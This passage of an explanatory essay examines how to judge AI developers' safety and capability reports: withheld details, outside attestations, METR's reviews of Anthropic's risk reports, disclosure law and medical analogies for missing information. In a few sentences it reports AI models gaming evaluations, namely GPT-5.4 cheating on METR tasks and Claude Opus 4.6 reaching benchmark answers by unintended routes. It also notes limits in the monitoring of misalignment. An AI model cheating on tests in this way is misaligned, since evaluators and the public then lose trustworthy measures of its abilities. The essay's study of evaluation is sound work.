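But full reporting is often how people discover such faults, which a vague report would have hidden. For example, if a developer writes that it sent 300 single-message requests and counted refusals, any informed reader can see what it didn't test. Bean and colleagues could do their review only because the 445 papers described their tasks. Readers of the invented developer's write-up can likewise see that the test was about naming a faulty step, whereas the two-sentence version would have told them only that it covered "virology troubleshooting".

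The reply is half right about evaluation awareness. Because Anthropic published the 43%, cheema could point out what was missing, and readers had more reason to doubt the audit. But cheema couldn't use the model report to work out how the awareness affected behaviour, because that required more experiments. Outside experts who have only a document face the same limit. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of that report.

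Corrections provide some further support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. The error did not affect the reported scores, which came from a separate set that the model had not trained on. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 cases in which the model had reached an answer on a web-search benchmark, BrowseComp, by an unintended route. It blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Specific statements like these can be found wrong and corrected, whereas neither discovery would have contradicted a vague statement about "strong performance". But the corrections depended on information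 that Anthropic had and its readers didn't.

SWE-bench Verified is the hardest case for the reply. A developer could have described its own test run perfectly, and readers would have learned nothing about the 82 faulty problems. The evidence was in the problems and tests, which were public from the start. Even so, OpenAI's audit came 18 months after the release and took 64 runs of o3 and at least 828 reviews by engineers. But OpenAI noted that AI models now make such audits easier, and it used models to screen SWE-Bench Pro.

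Publishing the questions also helped cause the other fault, because public problems and solutions end up in training data. This is why OpenAI now wants to invest in privately written benchmarks. Private questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for errors, so the developer's account of its expert review may be the only evidence that the answer key is right.

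## Details withheld from the public, and who may check them

A developer can keep its test questions or other details private and still show them to someone outside the company. Many gaps in model reports are deliberate and some are sensible, so readers need to know why a detail is missing and whether anyone independent has seen it.

### Why developers leave things out

Some details are dangerous to publish. The invented developer's answer key names the step that ruined each of 48 virology experiments, so it could help someone trying to grow a virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also warns of attention hazards in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. A report can do harm just by drawing people's attention to a misuse they hadn't considered.

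Questions also lose their value once models have seen them, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible.

Commercial secrecy is another reason companies withhold details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and names computing power and training as commercially sensitive subjects.

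Each of these reasons justifies some omissions but not others. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 48 questions, or that two virologists checked the autograder. The risk of leakage justifies hiding most of the questions, but not the one sample that STREAM requires. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding how the developer trained its model, but hardly the fields of study of the 12 undergraduates used to set the threshold. If a report omits that kind of detail without comment, it is more likely because the report was rushed than because the developer was being careful.

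A developer with a good reason can usually state it without giving the secret away. The invented developer could write "we used custom prompts" and leave it there, or it could write this:

> We do not publish our prompts, because they would help people get past the safeguards. We spent two weeks on the prompts and tried 14 versions. A government institute has read all 14.

A reader of the longer version learns what is missing, why, roughly how much work went into it and who has seen it. The reader can then ask whether the reason fits the missing detail, and whether the conclusion depends on that detail. Comparing the report with earlier ones also helps. If a developer reported the number of attempts for three models but omits it for the fourth, the omission is unlikely to be due to a newly discovered hazard.

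Redactions show only some of what a developer withheld, because they mark passages it wrote and then cut but not evidence it never put in the report. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it further non-public materials, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

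### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The forum sorts information from biological safety tests by who should see it. Its default is that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there | In the invented developer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations, a sample question | The 48 questions' format, one question with the virus's name removed, the 54% score, the undergraduates' average |
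| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model | Who might misuse the model and how, the prompts |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private datasets | The other 47 questions and the answer key, any working method of defeating the safeguards |

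Tier 1 covers more than many published reports do. It includes a sample question for every benchmark, with hazardous parts removed, but Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes human baselines, which Google's report lacked and which the forum thinks would probably not add to the risk. The forum, the developers' own trade body, gives no general reason for leaving out either item.

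The forum and STREAM disagree about how much to publish on threat models and elicitation. STREAM wants a threat model in the public report, while the forum would share a fully specified one only with trusted networks. For full marks on elicitation, STREAM also requires details that the forum would put in tier 2. The forum notes that many experts wanted those details public, but not enough agreed to put them in tier 1. As a compromise, it proposes publishing the amount of effort, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as whether the model had tools.

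The forum suggests that evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A developer could also share its test questions more widely when it retires the test.

For several items, the tier depends on the test result. The forum would keep the tested model's name private if the test exposed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim is less hazardous to document, and outsiders need the details to check it.

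This asymmetry makes sense, but if developers publish full details only after reassuring results, a sudden lack of detail is a sign of a worrying one, which attackers can recognize as easily as regulators. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details it will withhold whatever the score, and filing that decision with an outside party. It will still need an exception for unexpected findings.

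### What an attestation has to say

STREAM accepts an independent party's attestation in place of a sensitive detail, so a developer can follow the forum's tiers and still score well. Readers must then rely on the attestation. If it says only that "an independent institute has reviewed the withheld material", they learn that a review took place but not what the reviewers found.

A useful attestation for the invented developer might read:

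> The developer gave us all 48 questions, the answer key, the prompts and the logs of all ten runs. We did not have access to the model. We drew 12 questions at random, and our virologists found no errors in them. The logs match the published scores. We think a skilled user could improve on the prompts with another week's work, so the model may be able to score higher than 54%. Nothing else we saw would change the developer's conclusion. The developer paid us a fixed fee. It could ask us to remove hazardous details but not to change our findings, and it asked for no removals.

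The random draw matters because it makes a reviewer likely to find errors if there are many. If eight of the 48 answers in the key were wrong, a reviewer who could recognise the errors and checked 12 answers at random would miss all eight only about 8% of the time. If the developer chooses the 12, the reviewer may never see a wrong answer, so finding no errors is much weaker evidence that the key is correct. The attestation therefore has to include how many items the reviewer examined and who picked them.

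The sentence about the prompts shows whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens the conclusion, which readers can't work out from the public report. Without that sentence, an outsider might reasonably assume that the hidden details support the published claim, since the reviewer put its name to the statement.

METR already publishes statements of this kind, including two that are short enough for any attestation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to METR's conclusions. In a thread about the report, METR added that each company could approve which of its non-public evidence became public, but had no editorial control.

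It also matters whether the reviewer inspected evidence or took the developer's word. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI when it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Answers to well-chosen questions are useful, and a company takes a risk if it answers falsely. But answers can still be false, as when trial investigators sometimes denied in interviews that they had omitted outcomes listed in their own protocols. An attestation should therefore separate the developer's answers from what the reviewer saw in logs.

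### METR's comparison of two versions of one report

Medical researchers learned what papers left out by reading the protocols. The closest AI case is METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. In the section on misalignment, the danger that the models pursue aims their developers don't want, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

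Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the internal version, call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

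After reading examples withheld from the public report, the reviewers judged Anthropic's monitoring of its models to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would therefore have slightly overrated the company's monitoring, though the overall conclusion still held.

This is the reverse of what Vale and colleagues found in cancer trials, where the extra material removed the doubts about most of the trials that had looked doubtful. One section of one report can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic chose to take part. The comparison is also shallower than the medical ones, because an internal report is still the company's own account of its work. METR was like someone comparing a published paper with a longer draft by the same authors, and could not have seen any differences between the account and the underlying logs.

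Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, with minor wording changes and an improvement to its methods after Anthropic's comments. It is mildly reassuring about Anthropic that a critical review came out under these terms. But readers can't count the reviews that a veto has stopped, just as journal readers in the 1990s couldn't count the trials that went unpublished.

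METR's other reviews show that fuller access can help or hurt a company's case. METR (2026) had the report and some non-public materials when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models could not automate research and development in any field. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the models, with crude answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

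In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report with much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

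Anthropic used that right heavily in the review's accompanying assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment, in which METR states that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's description of a remedy, a table of the important evidence that shows which parts METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also concedes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

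In earlier reviews, the difference between the public version and the reviewer's was easier to describe. METR (2026) received a copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five passages that the public version lacked. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Giving the reviewer both versions is the best of these arrangements, because the reviewer can see exactly what the public is missing.

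### What outside evaluators should report

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI gives the fullest statement by a developer of what it wants from outside evaluators' reports. It asks evaluators to state which kind of claim the test supports: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that it outperforms another model. Each kind of claim needs a different set-up. A comparison requires the same tools and budget for every model, and a test of what a model can do requires the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have.

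OpenAI wants the report to state the cost and the budget, including turns, attempts, hours and tokens (the units of text a model processes). In a cyberattack exercise run by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. An evaluator who sees performance still rising at the top budget should call the score a lower bound.

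The evaluator should also describe how it looked for faults in its own result. OpenAI gives METR's test of GPT-5.4 as an example. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Because readers have both figures, they can see how much the estimate depends on what counts as cheating.

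The playbook has some large gaps. It doesn't cover tests of misalignment or of how a model tends to behave. It allows evaluators to omit details for security or confidentiality without marking the omission or giving a reason. Unlike AEF-1, it doesn't cover who pays the evaluator or who decides what gets published. OpenAI gains some influence over tests of its own models by sending evaluators guidance on how to get the best out of them. It probably knows its models best, so evaluators shouldn't ignore the advice, but they should disclose that they had it.

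### Independence and the September pledge

In September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

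Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, which differ in what an evaluator can publish:

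- At the first level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level for its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.
- At the second, they get more information and don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. The evaluator can challenge these in public.
- The third adds access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR was the only evaluator there in October.

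A reader who finds an outside review attached to a risk report should therefore check the review's level first. The October review of the misalignment section was done under the older terms, which included a veto. SecureBio's policy is that developers can't remove unfavourable findings, but a developer that can refuse publication can still keep those findings from the public. Reuters reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

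Reuters reported that in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

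In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force many METR staff to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also makes the stronger case on the bank comparison, because AI companies choose their reviewers, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

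METR's findings suggest that it isn't lenient toward Anthropic. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, and its November review raised the possibility that a threshold had been crossed, which Anthropic would have had reason to play down. But an honest evaluator can still depend on the companies for its work. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR acknowledges on its website that companies give it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. This is a smaller conflict than a fee tied to the result, but it still belongs in the attestation.

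### What the law requires

The three main sets of rules differ in whether the fuller version goes to a regulator or stays with the company.

The EU's code of practice gives the regulator the most detail. Signatories send the AI Office their model reports almost unredacted. They should include reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why they had none. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines.

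California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and puts more weight on publication. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The state can penalise developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

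SB 53 comes close to a legal definition of a reasoned omission. A company can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of redaction it made and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But these duties cover only redactions, and the document itself only has to contain summaries. A developer that never put the number of test questions in the document hasn't redacted it, so a report could comply with SB 53 and score very badly on STREAM.

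New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law on what large developers must publish. It requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

| Rules | Who gets the results | What the company can withhold |
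|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office gets the full report, and the public may get a summary | From the Office, only what national security law requires. From the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| SB 53 | The public gets summaries and results, and a state office gets summaries on internal use | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with a description and a justification |
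| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California, with a new state office | Much as in California |

Congress could still change the rules in both states. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the draft as stronger in some ways than an earlier proposal and weaker in others.

None of these laws gives readers of the public report the details that STREAM requires. But the AI Office receives both the fuller report and whatever the company publishes, so its staff could make the same comparison as METR for every company that signed.

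### How much should be public

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the attention to auditing has come too early. Cotra works at METR but was giving her personal views. She writes about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague for an auditor to verify. She argues that the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should publish as much of theirs as possible. Other scientists would then have to trust only that the investigators aren't lying, without also having to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

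When a reviewer such as METR attests that the hidden evidence supports a low estimate of risk, readers have to trust both that the reviewer saw the evidence and that it interpreted the evidence well.

Cotra expects openness to bring three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy them, which they rarely do now because private exchanges between competitors raise legal and social problems. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

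The best reply on the first benefit comes from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions in METR's November work in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Cotra hopes competitors will read one another's reports, which is what McCandlish fears. Either can be right, depending on whether a report teaches competitors how to monitor a model or how to build a stronger one.

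Safety and commercial reasons for withholding details are sometimes hard to separate. Details of how a company trains its model help to show whether the model learned to behave well or only to pass the tests, but they are also close to the company's most valuable secrets. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact the same passages, which makes the safety argument harder to take at face value. An evaluator that has read the passages can say whether publishing them would be dangerous, and under METR's current terms it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the content.

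The case for restriction is stronger for biological tests. Publishing the hypothetical developer's answer key would help other scientists check it, but it would also help an attacker, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. Cotra's argument still applies to most other details of the test, such as its size, the marking and the baseline.

Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on some redactions. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts METR used. When evidence has to stay private, a second evaluator could read the same material and form its own view before seeing the first evaluator's, as the analysts who scored model reports against STREAM did. If the two disagreed, the public would learn, without seeing the evidence,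 that it was open to interpretation. This would recover part of Cotra's third benefit, but it requires at least two evaluators with equal access, and in October only METR had Anthropic's highest level of access.

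## When to trust an unclear report

Most readers will never have METR's access, and many published reports leave out details without explanation. A regulator, a journalist or a possible buyer must still decide how much to trust a report like the invented developer's two-sentence version. Medical reviewers face the same problem when they combine published trials, and they have used two opposite rules to deal with it.

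### Two rules for a missing detail

The strict rule is to assume that researchers didn't take a precaution if their paper doesn't mention it. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* (Armijo-Olivo, Saltaji and colleagues, 2015) used a version of this rule on 393 trials of physical therapy. For 282 of them (72%), the trial's report didn't make clear whether the researchers had concealed the allocation, and the analysis grouped these trials with those where concealment was plainly inadequate.

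Trials with unclear or plainly bad concealment together showed larger treatment effects than well-concealed trials, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.30), though chance could explain the difference. Without the unclear trials, the difference was 0.26 (−0.04 to 0.55). Both estimates are imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if many of the unclear trials were sound and diluted the difference.

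The best argument for the strict rule is that researchers know what they did and readers don't. The researchers could have removed the doubt with one sentence, so it is fair to hold the omission against them. The rule also gives authors a reason to report more next time. However, it may exclude a lot of sound work. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 69% of meta-analyses lost statistical significance when trials with unclear or inadequate concealment were excluded. A supporter of the rule would say that those results had depended on untrustworthy trials. A critic would reply that a smaller sample often loses significance even if every excluded trial was sound.

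The lenient rule is "do not assume it was not done". Devereaux and colleagues recommended this rule after surveying researchers whose papers didn't mention concealment, nearly all of whom said they had used it. The best argument for the rule is that the strict rule would have been wrong about almost all of those trials. But in the same survey, the strict rule would have been right about blinding patients in four cases out of five.

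The survey answers may also be too favourable. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, describe a survey that asked 104 researchers who had been blinded in their "double-blind" trials. The data analysts had been blinded according to 43% of the researchers, but only 3% of the published articles mentioned it. For the people writing the paper, the figures were 19% and 0%. Higgins, Altman and Sterne think the researchers' answers are unlikely to be true. Devereaux and colleagues found a similar figure for data analysts (50%), so their survey may have the same problem.

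*Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* (Kakouris, Piagkou and colleagues, 2026) applied the lenient rule to 46 studies. Half of them didn't describe concealment. The reviewers coded these as "not specified" and warned readers not to treat the code as a finding of poor method. This is careful record-keeping, but anyone acting on the results also needs to know how likely the method was to be sound. Neither rule helps with that, because each treats every omission the same way, whoever wrote the report and whatever is missing.

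### How Cochrane's tools handle missing information

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has tried a compromise between the two rules. In its original tool, reviewers rated each possible source of bias in a trial as low, high or unclear risk, and they usually chose "unclear" if the paper gave too little detail.

Reviewers could also write "probably done" or "probably not done" if they gave a reason. Higgins, Altman and Sterne use invented trials to show how the same words can support either answer. If a paper states only that "patients were randomly allocated", the researchers probably did randomise if their earlier papers clearly describe random sequences, but probably didn't if they had used the same phrase for a similar trial that assigned patients alternately. A reader of model reports can interpret a phrase such as "custom elicitation" in the same way, by checking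 what the same team meant by it in earlier reports.

The current tool, RoB 2, limits when reviewers can treat a report as unclear. According to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), reviewers answer factual questions about the trial with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". They can choose "no information" only if the paper lacks the details and the circumstances don't make a guess reasonable. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator but the paper doesn't describe the randomisation, reviewers may still answer "probably yes" when asked whether allocation was concealed.

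The effect of a "no information" answer depends on the question. If the question is about signs of a problem, the answer counts as no evidence of that problem. If it is about something authors are expected to report, such as whether any patients dropped out, the missing information is itself a reason for concern. This distinction is sensible, but the first rule is generous when applied to AI. Developers seldom disclose how much their training data overlaps with their tests, so a report that doesn't mention leaked questions is little evidence that none leaked.

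Kakouris and colleagues used RoB 2 but interpreted it more leniently than the handbook does. They wrote that a rating of "some concerns" requires positive evidence that something could have biased the result. Under the handbook's version, researchers can get a worse rating for leaving out an expected detail, which gives them a reason to include it.

In *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) go further than RoB 2. They object that the old "unclear" rating left out reasonable inferences. For five of their tool's six core items, reviewers must choose between "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no". Reviewers first judge what happened in the trial, then separately judge how much bias it could have caused.

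There is some evidence that reviewers guess well when a report is unclear. In *Specific instructions for estimating unclearly reported blinding status in randomized trials*, Akl, Sun and colleagues (2012) had pairs of reviewers use detailed instructions to judge who was blinded in 233 trials, and then asked the trials' authors. The reviewers' judgements matched the authors' answers 84% of the time for data analysts and 100% for health care providers. But only 46% of the authors replied, and authors can be wrong about their own trials. The two reviewers in each pair also agreed only moderately about data analysts (kappa 0.42).

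Nobody has run this test on AI safety reports. Reviewers of medical trials know from long experience which teams usually conceal allocation, but readers of AI safety reports have only a few years of reports to learn from.

### What an omission does to the odds

A reader can use rough numbers to calculate how much it should matter that a report omits a precaution. If 100 teams have run the same kind of safety test, and 60 of them ran it soundly, the reader's prior that any one team's test was sound is 60%. The prior is the reader's belief before seeing whether the report describes the precaution.

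Now suppose that 58% of the sound teams leave the precaution out of their reports. In the cancer trials studied by Soares and colleagues, 58% of papers didn't report adequate concealment, although every trial had it. Suppose also that 95% of the weak teams leave it out, since a few will admit that they skipped it. The 95% is an assumption, because none of those cancer trials had poor concealment. The precaution will then be missing from about 35 reports by sound teams and 38 by weak ones. Since 35 of these 73 reports come from sound teams, the omission lowers the reader's confidence from 60% to about 48%.

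If sound teams left the precaution out of only 10% of reports, it would be missing from six of their reports and the same 38 from weak teams. Confidence that a report omitting it came from a sound team would fall to 6 in 44, or about 14%.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the prior, s is the share of sound teams that leave the detail out and w is the share of weak teams that do, then:

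probability that the method is sound = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × w)

| Prior | If 58% of sound teams leave it out | If 10% of sound teams leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 4% |
| 60% | 48% | 14% |
| 90% | 85% | 49% |

In this table, the lenient rule is nearly right when an established team omits something few people mention, because the team has probably done it. The strict rule is nearly right when an unknown team omits something nearly every careful evaluator mentions, because the team probably hasn't done it. If s and w are equal, the omission doesn't change the prior.

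An omission counts against a report to the extent that good evaluators would normally have included the detail. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues scored contained a sample question, so its absence from any one of them was weak evidence about that developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both included expert scores on the virology test, so Google's omission of them was stronger evidence. As more developers adopt checklists such as STREAM, an omission that meant little in a 2025 report will count more against a later one.

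The significance of a missing detail also depends on the length of the report. A press summary leaves out nearly everything, so one missing detail is unsurprising. If a 28,000-word report describes the developer's prompts, graders and baseline but not the version of the model it tested, the reader has more reason to ask why that was left out.

When a report omits several details, the omissions probably have one cause, such as a page limit or a rushed release. Applying the 58% and 95% figures separately to five omissions would count that cause five times and lower a reader's confidence from 60% to 11%. It is safer to treat the omissions in a short report as one piece of evidence, and to look more closely at any omission that stands out in an otherwise detailed report.

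Whether to rely on the report also depends on the decision being made. A 48% chance that the test was sound may be good enough for a company choosing a model to summarise its meetings, but it is far too low for a regulator considering a release that nobody can reverse.

### Why economists expect an omission to be bad news

An argument from economics, known as the unravelling result, goes further than the Bayesian calculation and implies that readers should assume the worst. Grossman and Milgrom each published it in 1981. Suppose five developers have tests that each deserve a different grade from 1 to 5, and buyers can't see the grades, so they treat every developer as a 3, the average. The developer with the 5 gains by proving its grade. The other four now average 2.5, so the developer with the 4 proves its grade too, and the remaining three average 2. The developers with the 3 and then the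 2 do the same, until only the worst developer has a reason to keep quiet. Buyers who understand this will give a 1 to any developer that doesn't disclose its grade.

On this view, disclosure doesn't need to be compulsory because the market will produce it. But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, list eight assumptions behind this result and call many of them strong. They don't discuss AI, but most of the assumptions fit AI developers badly.

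| Assumption | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | No. A team may write good prompts and a bad answer key |
| Sellers know their own quality | Partly. A developer that never checked its autograder doesn't know its error rates |
| Disclosure is free | For the number of questions, yes. For prompts that would help attackers, no |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards one another | No. A few large companies compete, and some fear that rivals will learn from their reports |
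| Buyers will pay for any gain in quality | Doubtful. Most customers pay for a capable model and few ask how good the virology test was |
| Buyers are alike | No. Regulators, customers, journalists and attackers all read the same report |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller doesn't disclose | Often not, judging by the experiment below |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | No. Nobody has compared a set of model reports with the developers' logs |

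The original result also requires that sellers can prove what they disclose. A developer can publish a sample question, but an outsider can't check a claim that the testers "tried hard" without seeing the logs or trusting an attestation.

When an assumption fails, an omission is usually weaker evidence of a bad method. If disclosure takes money or effort, only developers above some level of quality disclose, so middling developers stay quiet along with the bad ones. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes Dye's 1985 finding that low-quality sellers can also hide among sellers who don't know their own quality. In AI, a developer that found its autograder unreliable and didn't report it looks the same as one that never checked.

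Sometimes a whole industry has a reason to withhold information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the information would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer with the best test for a worrying ability might hesitate to disclose details for the same reason.

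Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

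Readers of safety reports get very little feedback of that kind, because outsiders rarely rerun a developer's test. SecureBio's retest of o1 and o3 was an exception. A reader who shares the players' habits will therefore tend to trust unclear reports too much. But the game was much simpler than a model report. Developers may leave out a detail because publishing it would be dangerous or because somebody forgot it, so the experiment doesn't show that readers should always assume the worst.

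The economic argument is strongest for details that are easy and harmless to publish and that the developer certainly knows, such as the number of questions, the model version and the date when the testers set the threshold. A reader should start close to the strict rule for these details. The argument is weakest for elicitation prompts and detailed threat models, because a developer with an excellent test may have good reasons to withhold them.

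The experiment also suggests that regulators could reduce omissions by announcing that they will treat certain missing details as steps not taken, since people withhold less when they expect others to be suspicious. However, Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that sellers who must disclose what they know may choose to know less. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. A developer that had to publish its autograder's error rates might likewise stop measuring them, unless admitting that it hadn't measured them also counted against it.

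### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

A reader can more safely trust an unclear report when it concludes that a model has an ability than when it concludes that the model lacks one. Suppose the invented developer had instead reported that the model scored 65% on an internal virology test, above the 60% threshold, so it may be able to help a novice. A reader would still know nothing about the prompts, the refusals or the limits on the model's answers. But if the testers wrote a poor prompt or counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's real ability is higher than 65%, and the conclusion still holds. If they made the same mistakes in the test that produced the published 54%, that result could be falsely reassuring, because the model's real ability could be above the threshold.

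Medical reviewers reason the same way. Higgins, Altman and Sterne advise them to consider the likely direction of a bias as well as its size. If every flaw in a set of trials would make a treatment look less effective than it is, and the trials still show that it works, reviewers can conclude that it does. The RoB 2 handbook adds that reviewers shouldn't guess the direction without a clear reason.

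The consequences of a mistake support the same conclusion. A developer that wrongly believes its model is dangerous spends money on unnecessary safeguards, while one that wrongly believes its model is harmless may release it without enough protection.

There are exceptions, because some mistakes raise a score. The most important mistake is leaking test items. Suppose the model can answer half of the 48 virology questions unaided, but 12 of them appeared with their answers in its training data. It gets those 12 right, plus half of the other 36, and scores 30 out of 48, or 62.5%. A developer would report that the model had passed the threshold, although its ability is well below it. Lenient marking and several attempts per question can have the same effect. So can cheating by the model, as METR found with GPT-5.4.

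| Claim | Omissions that could reverse it | Omissions that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | Leaked questions, several attempts, lenient marking, a threshold set too low | Weak prompts, refusals, tight limits on time or length |
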